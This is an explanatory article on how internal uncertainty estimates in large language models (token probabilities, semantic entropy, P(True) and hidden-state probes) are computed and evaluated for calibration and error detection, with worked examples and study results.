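# Internal uncertainty estimates in large language models and how they help users detect errors

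## Internal uncertainty and how its quality is measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Some of the numbers it computes along the way help indicate whether the finished answer is wrong. An internal uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong. Researchers compute it from the model's probabilities, from several answers to the same question, or from the vectors inside the network. One aim of this research field, called uncertainty quantification, is to warn users about doubtful answers that look no different from sound ones.

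*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) scored the uncertainty of each factual claim in short biographies written by language models. One claim was "Marie Stopes died on October 20, 1958." Stopes, a British author, actually died on October 2. The sentence shows no sign of doubt, but the claim's uncertainty score was 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is one minus a probability derived from the model's predictions, so the probability for the date was only about 0.18, which someone reading the biography would not see.

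An uncertainty score does not settle whether a claim is true. In the same set of examples, a claim that Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute received the maximum uncertainty of 1.0, although a human annotator judged it true. "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the annotator judged false, scored only 0.141. Showing that a signal exists therefore does not show that it separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither finding would establish that people who see the signal make better decisions, that is, accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance).

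### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using the earlier tokens. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state.

From the last hidden state the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, the probability of a token y after the text x is

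P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ exp(L(z; x)),

where L is the logit and the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only three candidates for a day of the month are in play, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing, because only the differences count. The softmax therefore hands out a full unit of probability whether or not any of the candidates is a good one.

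The model then picks one token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, it would pick the second candidate above in about a quarter of runs. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the leading candidate's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The model adds only the chosen token to the text, so the answer does not show the probabilities of the rejected candidates. The process then repeats for the next token.

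*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty at each step by the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Entropy stays near zero at most steps and spikes at a few. The study also examined the step at which nine Qwen and Llama models committed to an answer. In 16% to 47% of the wrong outputs, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at that step.

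### Where the uncertainty can be read

Token probabilities are the most direct source of uncertainty estimates. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter can serve as the score. Longer answers require combining many token probabilities into one score. Users can't always get these probabilities, because the company that runs a model decides what to release. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), Gemini did not expose token probabilities when the paper was written, and ChatGPT gave them for at most five candidate tokens per position.

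Measuring the spread of sampled answers requires no such access. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which an open-source model was asked for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, but only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced 3 July (or 7 March, if "03-07" is read month first), 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each date looks like a fact on its own, but the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing. Semantic entropy, a widely used estimate, measures this spread after grouping answers that have the same meaning.

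Hidden states are the third source. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the idea that the vectors behind factual and false answers occupy different regions of the vector space, so a small classifier, called a probe, can learn to tell them apart. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares how much computation the sources require. Token probabilities require a single run of the model and probes about the same, while sampling requires one run per sample. However, a probe needs access to the network's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not normally have.

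All three can fail on the same answer. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that was asked to divide a third by a half. It answered 6 instead of two-thirds and repeated the same mistaken calculation in its other samples, so its semantic entropy was exactly 0. A wrong answer for which the internal estimate shows little or no uncertainty is called a confident error. Token probabilities have the same weakness. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that assigned high probability to the tokens of a false claim that Android was introduced in June 2007. The correct month is November.

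Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model expresses in the text it generates. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides it into numbers that the model reports on request and hedging phrases in its prose. The model generates both by the same process as its answer, and a chatbot's claim to be "95% sure" is not guaranteed to match the model's underlying probabilities.

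The wording of a language model's answers often does not reflect its internal uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) tested five GPT and Gemini models on factual questions, sampling 20 more answers to each question and checking how many contradicted the first. When simply told to answer, the models did not hedge at all, even when their sampled answers conflicted. Instructing them to express uncertainty produced some hedges, but these were only weakly related to how much the samples disagreed. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets and also found that wording was a poor guide to how much a model's answers varied.

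Whether token probabilities are more reliable than a model's stated confidence seems to depend on the model and on how it is asked. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found token probabilities more reliable than models' judgments about their own output. Yona and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues, who found the opposite for models trained on human feedback.

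### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A model may assign a low probability to a correct answer because the question is ambiguous. "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?" may refer to the book or the film, and for the film, to the premiere or the general release. A model that has learned all of these dates correctly can still spread its probability across them. Uncertainty that comes from the question or the data is called aleatoric. "When was the first airline meal served during a flight?" has one answer, so variation in the model's answers points to a gap in what it has learned, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Both questions come from Yona and colleagues, who use the two terms the opposite way from most of the literature.

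The cases call for different responses. For the ambiguous question, a helpful reply states which event it is dating, and for the other, it expresses doubt or refers the user to a source. Users cannot tell from a raw probability which case applies. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) explains that if a question has two equally good answers, a measure of reliability should give each a score of 1. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, however, so raising one answer's probability much above one half lowers the other's. A model may also split probability between "art" and "painting" when the fact it is about to report is not in doubt. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) therefore concludes that the likelihood of a token sequence mixes variation in language with uncertainty about meaning and cannot by itself separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

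Experimenters mostly avoid ambiguous questions. Plaut and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because each has exactly one correct option, and Yona and colleagues tried to remove ambiguous questions from their data. Such results give a fairly clear picture of missing knowledge, but they are a less certain guide to ordinary use, where people often ask vague questions and a warning may mean only that the question was unclear.

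### Calibration

The scores a model gives its answers can be good in two ways. The first is calibration, which means that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other score.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's scores are from perfect calibration. Researchers sort the answers by score into bins, usually ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and is zero for perfect calibration.

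The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is again the best value, but calibration alone is not enough to reach it, because every right answer must have a confidence score of 1 and every wrong answer a score of 0.

Take five answers, three right and two wrong. The right ones score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.09, which average to a Brier score of about 0.16. Each answer falls into a bin of its own, with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, and the calibration error comes to 0.34. (Five answers are far too few to estimate calibration in earnest, but they show the working.)

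### Discrimination

The other quality is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers scoring above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers scoring above it, as the cut-off varies. Plaut and colleagues also give an equivalent definition that is easier to use, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and chance gives 0.5.

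Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs to compare. The right answers at 0.9 and 0.8 are each scored higher than both wrong ones, so four pairs are in the correct order. The right answer at 0.6 is scored higher than the wrong one at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Suppose the model gives every answer a score of 0.6. Three of the five answers (60%) are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But it can't help users find errors, because right and wrong answers get the same score. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this constant score to argue that a well-calibrated model may still be unable to identify its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues give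 the opposite example of a model that always scores 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong. These scores are poorly calibrated, but a cut-off at 0.85 would catch every error.

| Scores on the same five answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6; wrong: 0.7, 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for each right answer, 0.8 for each wrong one | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

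The score in the last row has the worst calibration error and Brier score of the three, but it is the only one that would let a user reject every wrong answer and keep every right one. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Using some questions with known answers, an engineer can relabel 0.9 as a value near 1 and 0.8 as a value near 0, which corrects the calibration without changing the ranking. Relabelling cannot make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones, because that score is the same for every answer.

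Calibration and discrimination also diverge in real models. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets and found their probabilities consistently overconfident. More accurate models were not better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, indistinguishable from zero), but they were better at discrimination. Average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so applying the trend to much stronger ones is extrapolation. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on clinical questions. When uncertainty was measured by semantic entropy, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC and some of the worst calibration. For comparison, Yona and colleagues put the usual AUROC on realistic factual questions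 between 0.70 and 0.85.

Two confidence signals can have similar Brier scores even when one is much better at helping a user tell correct answers from wrong ones. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination and compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it gave its answer letter. For GPT-4o, the Brier scores were 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. But GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.89 would also have produced a Brier score of about 0.10. AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates correct answers from wrong ones, was roughly 0.7 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability.

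## Token probabilities and semantic entropy

The token probability that ranked GPT-4o's exam answers well was easy to compute because each answer was a single letter. A free-text answer has many tokens, and a model can state the same fact in many ways. Most estimates based on probabilities and sampled answers are attempts to deal with these two complications.

### Probabilities over listed options

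For multiple-choice questions the method is simple. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied it to 14,042 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from high-school subjects to professional examinations. They gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each question with its four options and read the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five likeliest next tokens. They then rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 1:

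P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)).

Suppose the answer letters in a multiple-choice question have probabilities of 0.60, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. The remaining 0.20 belongs to tokens that are not options, such as "The". Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.80, gives 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, so the model's confidence in its answer is 0.75.

The rescaled probabilities compare the options only with one another, so they add up to 1 even when every option is wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model's accuracy and calibration both fell, and it chose the new option too rarely.

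The prompt also has to list the answer options. Without them, the model splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although both are right.

### Sequence probability and token entropy

For an answer s of N tokens to a question x, the model's probability for the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

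log P(s | x) = Σ log P(sᵢ | s₍<ᵢ₎, x),

where sᵢ is the i-th token and s₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. Every factor is at most 1, so long answers tend to score low. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty such tokens give 0.12, although the model was no less sure at any step.

The usual remedy is length normalization, which divides the sum by N. Both answers then score log 0.9, or about −0.105. (Perplexity, another common score, is the exponential of the negative of this average, here 1.11.) Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that dividing by length amounts to assuming long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests, normalization made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage with both short and long reference answers, but none on TriviaQA, whose reference answers are mostly a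 word or a short phrase.

Averaging can also hide doubt about the one token that matters. In a twenty-token sentence, for example, nineteen tokens might have a probability of 0.99 and the year 0.2. The average log-probability then corresponds to 0.91 per token, which looks reliable. If the model gives the same year in a three-token answer whose other two tokens have a probability of 0.99, the average corresponds to 0.58, although the model is equally unsure of the year.

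Token entropy, the −Σ p log p of the next-token distribution, depends on the probabilities of all the candidate tokens, including those not chosen. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 2.65 nats. The chosen token's probability is the same in both cases, but the entropy is higher when the remaining probability is spread over more alternatives. To score a whole answer, one can average the entropies of its tokens or take the highest.

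### Asking the model about its own answer

Another way to get a single number for a free-text answer is to put a second question to the model. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score of this kind, P(True). The prompt repeats the original question, presents the model's answer as a "proposed answer", and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability of the first option, rescaled over the two:

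P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

The alternatives are now "true" and "false", so probability is no longer split among different wordings of the answer. But the estimate depends on how well the model can judge its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones.

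Kadavath and colleagues got better results by showing the model several of its sampled answers before asking it whether one of them was right. For the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", they listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and then asked whether Monroe was right. This helped considerably on tasks with short answers and less on programming and mathematical word problems. With all these aids, the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

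Steyvers and colleagues later used a version of P(True) with GPT-4o mini on 5,000 trivia questions, reading the two probabilities through OpenAI's commercial interface.

### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about fact

The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as on the fact it states, as in the split between "art" and "painting" described earlier. Kuhn and colleagues show how this affects entropy with two sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?" In the first, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. In the second, it gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Both sets have an entropy of 0.94, because the formula uses only the probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning leaves the first set's entropy at 0.94. The second set becomes 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which lowers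 its entropy to 0.33.

Calibration is also hard to define for free text because the correct answer can be phrased in many ways. Calculating the probability a model gives it would require adding up the probabilities of every possible phrasing, which is not feasible. Kuhn and colleagues therefore judge their estimates by AUROC instead of the Brier score.

### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings needed in the Paris example. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). The computation has three steps.

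First, the model answers the same question several times, using sampling so that the answers can differ. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1. They also generated one answer at a temperature of 0.1, close to the model's most probable reply, and graded that one as right or wrong.

Second, a program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The program checks each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise entailment. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found the model correct in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check entailment.

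Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because a more specific answer entails a vaguer one. For example, "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not vice versa. This rule can overstate uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave the full date while others gave only the year. The program put them in separate groups and reported high uncertainty, although the answers did not conflict.

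Third, the program adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x),

where P(c | x) is the share of probability that belongs to meaning c, rescaled so that the groups found in the sample add up to 1. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(c | x). Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well.

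Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats.

If all ten samples give the same answer in different words, they form a single group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0. If all ten mean different things, the entropy is the natural log of 10, or about 2.30. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded samples would score 2.30 whether or not they agreed.

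A model can score 0 on ten samples and still sometimes give a different answer. If it does so 5% of the time, the different answer will be absent from about 60% of ten-sample sets (0.95 to the tenth power) and 77% of five-sample sets.

The score also describes the question as a whole, so a user who receives the lone answer in the 6–3–1 example would see the same 0.90 as a user who receives the majority answer. SelfCheckGPT, a related method, avoids this by measuring how much the sampled answers contradict the reply the user sees.

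Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong and arbitrary answers, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

There is some disagreement about what semantic entropy measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticises the original proposal for lacking a proper theoretical basis and derives semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, yet they present the method as a way to detect missing knowledge. An ambiguous question can also produce a high score, because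 its correct answers may fall into several groups with different meanings.

### Results then and now

In the first experiments, Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of open models, and drew ten answers to each of about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA. On TriviaQA, the largest model (30 billion parameters) gave answers to a question that had an average of 1.89 different meanings when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while simply counting the different meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66.

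Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and elementary mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The comparison may understate P(True)'s potential, since the method improved with model size and the models were small by later standards.

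Researchers also applied semantic entropy to longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, from which they extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model generated questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy, averaged over each claim's questions, detected false claims better than either P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

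Newer comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* tested methods that need only a model's text, using two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on three sets of open-ended questions. Discrete semantic entropy with five samples ranked tenth of eleven sampling-based methods, though all eleven scored within three points of one another. Methods that asked the model to state probabilities for several candidate answers did better with the same effort or less.

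| Estimate | Responses generated per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer, after reasoning | 1 | 0.72 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidate answers | 1 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 (five samples and the graded answer) | 0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6 (five samples and the graded answer) | 0.78 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, combined over five responses | 5 | 0.83 |

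Semantic entropy did worst with GPT-5-mini, with an average AUROC of 0.72 over the three data sets, compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for the other models, possibly because five samples from a fairly accurate model often agree completely. Many right and wrong answers then tie at a score of 0, and ties pull AUROC towards 0.5.

The comparison used five samples, half the number that Farquhar and colleagues used, and did not include methods that read token probabilities, so it cannot show how semantic entropy now compares with them. The results weaken the case that semantic entropy is the best available estimate, but no other method performed best in every setting either.

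### Answer length and the grading of answers

All of these AUROC figures depend on which answers were graded as correct. Because there are thousands of free-text answers, researchers usually grade them with a program, and many programs measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Its common F1 form combines the share of the reference that the answer covers with the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the answer covers the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. The F1 score is 2/7, or about 0.29, so this correct answer counts as wrong at a cut-off of 0.3.

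A grader may mark a correct answer wrong because it is long, and a long answer is also likely to have a low sequence probability. The evaluation would then credit sequence probability with detecting an error, even though the answer was right. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem mathematically in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, AUROC becomes noisier and may drift towards 0.5, but no method gains an unfair advantage. If both depend on a common factor such as length, the ranking of methods is biased, and testing more questions will not remove the bias.

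They then compared eight uncertainty estimates on four models and four data sets, changing only the grading method. The ranking of the estimates changed with the grader. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty estimates under several word-overlap graders, but it ranked last when another language model did the grading.

Santilli and colleagues also had people label 450 answers, with four annotators for each. Language-model graders agreed most closely with the annotators, so the researchers recommend using them and checking them against human labels on each new task. They also warn that if a study uses the same language model to grade answers and to estimate uncertainty, the model's mistakes could inflate the result.

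These findings weaken the early evidence for sequence probability more than the case for semantic entropy. However, the standard form of semantic entropy includes sequence probabilities and may inherit some of their dependence on length. Kuhn and colleagues report similar results with other matching rules, but those rules also compared words. The 2026 evaluation used GPT-5.1 to grade its open-ended answers, so its rankings are less vulnerable to this error.

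### Post-training and calibration

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then post-train it to behave as an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. This training shifts the model's token probabilities towards the responses that earned the most reward.

In a short experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were well calibrated before RLHF and badly calibrated afterwards. A temperature of 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests. This temperature divides the logits by 2.5, which turns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two options into 0.76 and 0.24. As with the relabelling described earlier, this does not change the order of two-option scores such as P(True).

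Later results are consistent with this. The more accurate chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested were overconfident but still ranked answers well. The models in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments had also gone through post-training, and their samples varied enough for semantic entropy to work. However, calibration still needs to be measured separately for each current model, because the temperature of 2.5 comes from one company's 2022 models, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix.

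### Answers that follow long reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this changes what a token probability measures. The model computes the probability of the final answer after reading its own reasoning. Its overall probability for an answer a is an average over all the chains r it might have written:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(a | r, x).

Suppose 60% of the reasoning chains a model samples lead to one answer and 40% lead to another, and each chain makes its own answer 99% probable. The probability of the final answer given its chain will be 0.99 whichever answer appears, but the overall probability of the likelier answer is only about 0.6. The 0.99 figure leaves out most of the uncertainty, which was about which chain the model would write.

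Including the reasoning in the score does not solve the problem, because the score then depends mostly on hundreds of choices of phrasing. In a chain of 500 tokens, one doubtful token with a probability of 0.2 lowers the length-normalized probability by only about 0.3%.

Sampling works better in principle. If one draws ten complete responses and compares only their final answers, the 60–40 split will probably show up. The evaluation with GPT-5-mini used this approach because its models reasoned before they answered. It also tested a method that compares the reasoning step by step, which did relatively poorly, probably because two sound chains of reasoning can reach the same conclusion through different steps.

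There is little direct evidence on how reasoning affects these estimates. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied how much reasoning they requested from two open models and trained probes on the models' hidden states to detect wrong answers. On two multiple-choice data sets, the probes were generally least accurate when the model gave a one-sentence explanation. They did better with long reasoning, but often still worse than with direct answers. The pattern differed on some other tasks, and because the probes used hidden states, the experiment is only weak evidence about token probabilities.

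### The cost of repeated sampling

Sampling repeats text generation, the step that takes the most computation. Ten samples of a 20-token answer come to 200 tokens. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, ten samples come to more than 20,000. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

Grouping the answers usually takes less computation than generating them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each with two directions to check, but the program can skip many pairs because a new answer has to match only one member of an existing group. If all ten answers agree, nine pairs are enough. Kuhn and colleagues used a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, which could compare a pair faster than their main model could generate a single token. They also found that fewer than 20 samples were often sufficient. The method takes more computation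 when a large language model checks entailment, or when the text contains many claims that each need their own questions and samples.

Probes that predict semantic entropy from hidden states can avoid the extra samples, but only for someone who can read those states.

### Who can read which signal

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can compute every estimate described here. The developer of a closed model can do the same internally, as Kadavath and colleagues did at Anthropic. Outside users have only what the company's interface returns, and some estimates require more information than others.

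| Estimate | What an outside user needs |
|---|---|
| Probability over listed options | Log-probabilities of the option letters at one position |
| Sequence probability | The log-probability of every token in the answer |
| Token entropy | The full distribution at each step; a short list of top tokens gives only an approximation |
| P(True) | Log-probabilities of two tokens, in a second request |
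| Semantic entropy, standard form | Several sampled answers with their token log-probabilities |
| Semantic entropy, discrete form | Several sampled answers, as text only |

Steyvers and colleagues received a list of the five most likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which is generally enough for the option letters and for P(True). Access can change even for one model. GPT-4 did not provide its output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they used the discrete form of semantic entropy for it, but the probabilities were available by the time their paper appeared. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* describes restricted access as normal in 2026, with many leading commercial models providing neither logits nor hidden states.

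A developer who plans to rely on log-probabilities therefore has to check the documentation for the exact model and version. For a reasoning model, the developer also needs to know which tokens the log-probabilities cover. If the interface returns them only for the final answer, they may show the 0.99 from the earlier example without revealing the split between reasoning chains.

Someone using an ordinary chat window sees no probabilities, but can still apply the idea behind discrete semantic entropy by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Each attempt should be a new conversation, because otherwise the model has its earlier answer in context and might repeat it.

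## Probes trained on hidden states

Someone who runs an open-weight model can read the hidden states behind an answer as well as its probabilities. A probe, a small classifier trained on those states, estimates from a single run whether the answer is wrong. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes an early probe that used a model's hidden states to estimate the probability that a statement was true, either while the model read the statement or while it wrote it. The training labels recorded only whether each statement was true, so the probe did not detect lying in the ordinary sense, despite the paper's title. Later researchers kept the basic design but changed the probe's inputs and what it predicts.

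### Building a probe

To train a probe, researchers first have the model answer questions with known answers, and a grader marks each response right or wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) did this for four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They allowed answers of any length and excluded questions that a model refused to answer.

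For each answer, the researcher stores the hidden state h at one layer and one token, which in a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters is a list of roughly 4,000 numbers. The usual probe is a logistic regression on that list:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The probe multiplies each number in h by its own weight in w, adds the results and an offset b, and uses σ to turn the total into p, the probability that the answer is wrong. Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1 and an offset of −0.2. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, so p is about 0.65.

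During training, an optimizer adjusts the probe's weights w and offset b to make the total penalty over all the training answers as small as possible, while the language model stays unchanged. In the example, the penalty is −log 0.65, or about 0.43, if the answer was wrong and −log 0.35, or about 1.05, if it was right.

A probe with 4,096 weights can nearly always separate 256 training answers perfectly, even if their labels are shuffled at random. Good results on the training data are therefore weak evidence that the probe will work on new answers. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) measured this overfitting on 15,090 labelled responses. Without a limit on the probe's flexibility, its AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on new data. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers before fitting cut the gap to between 0.009 and 0.013.

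Researchers also choose the layer and other settings on a separate validation set, because picking the best of many layers on the test data would inflate the result. For example, in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) divided the TriviaQA questions into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 17,944 for testing.

Training a probe does not require many labelled answers. Srey and colleagues varied the number of labelled answers for Qwen3-8B and found that most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256. Running a linear probe adds almost no computation, since the model has already computed the hidden state and the probe needs only one multiplication per number in it.

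### Choosing the token and the layer

A response contains many tokens, each with a hidden state at every layer, and the choice of token can matter more than the choice of classifier. Many early probes read the last token of the response. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the tokens that determine whether the answer is right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives their AUROC figures for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia (TriviaQA), pronoun questions designed to expose gender bias (Winobias) and mathematics.

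| Score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit over the response | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Lowest logit within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

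Orgad and colleagues raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.18 by moving the probe from the end of the response to the exact answer. They had a language model find the exact answer in each response. This step adds little work for short factual replies, but many long replies have no single phrase that determines whether they are right.

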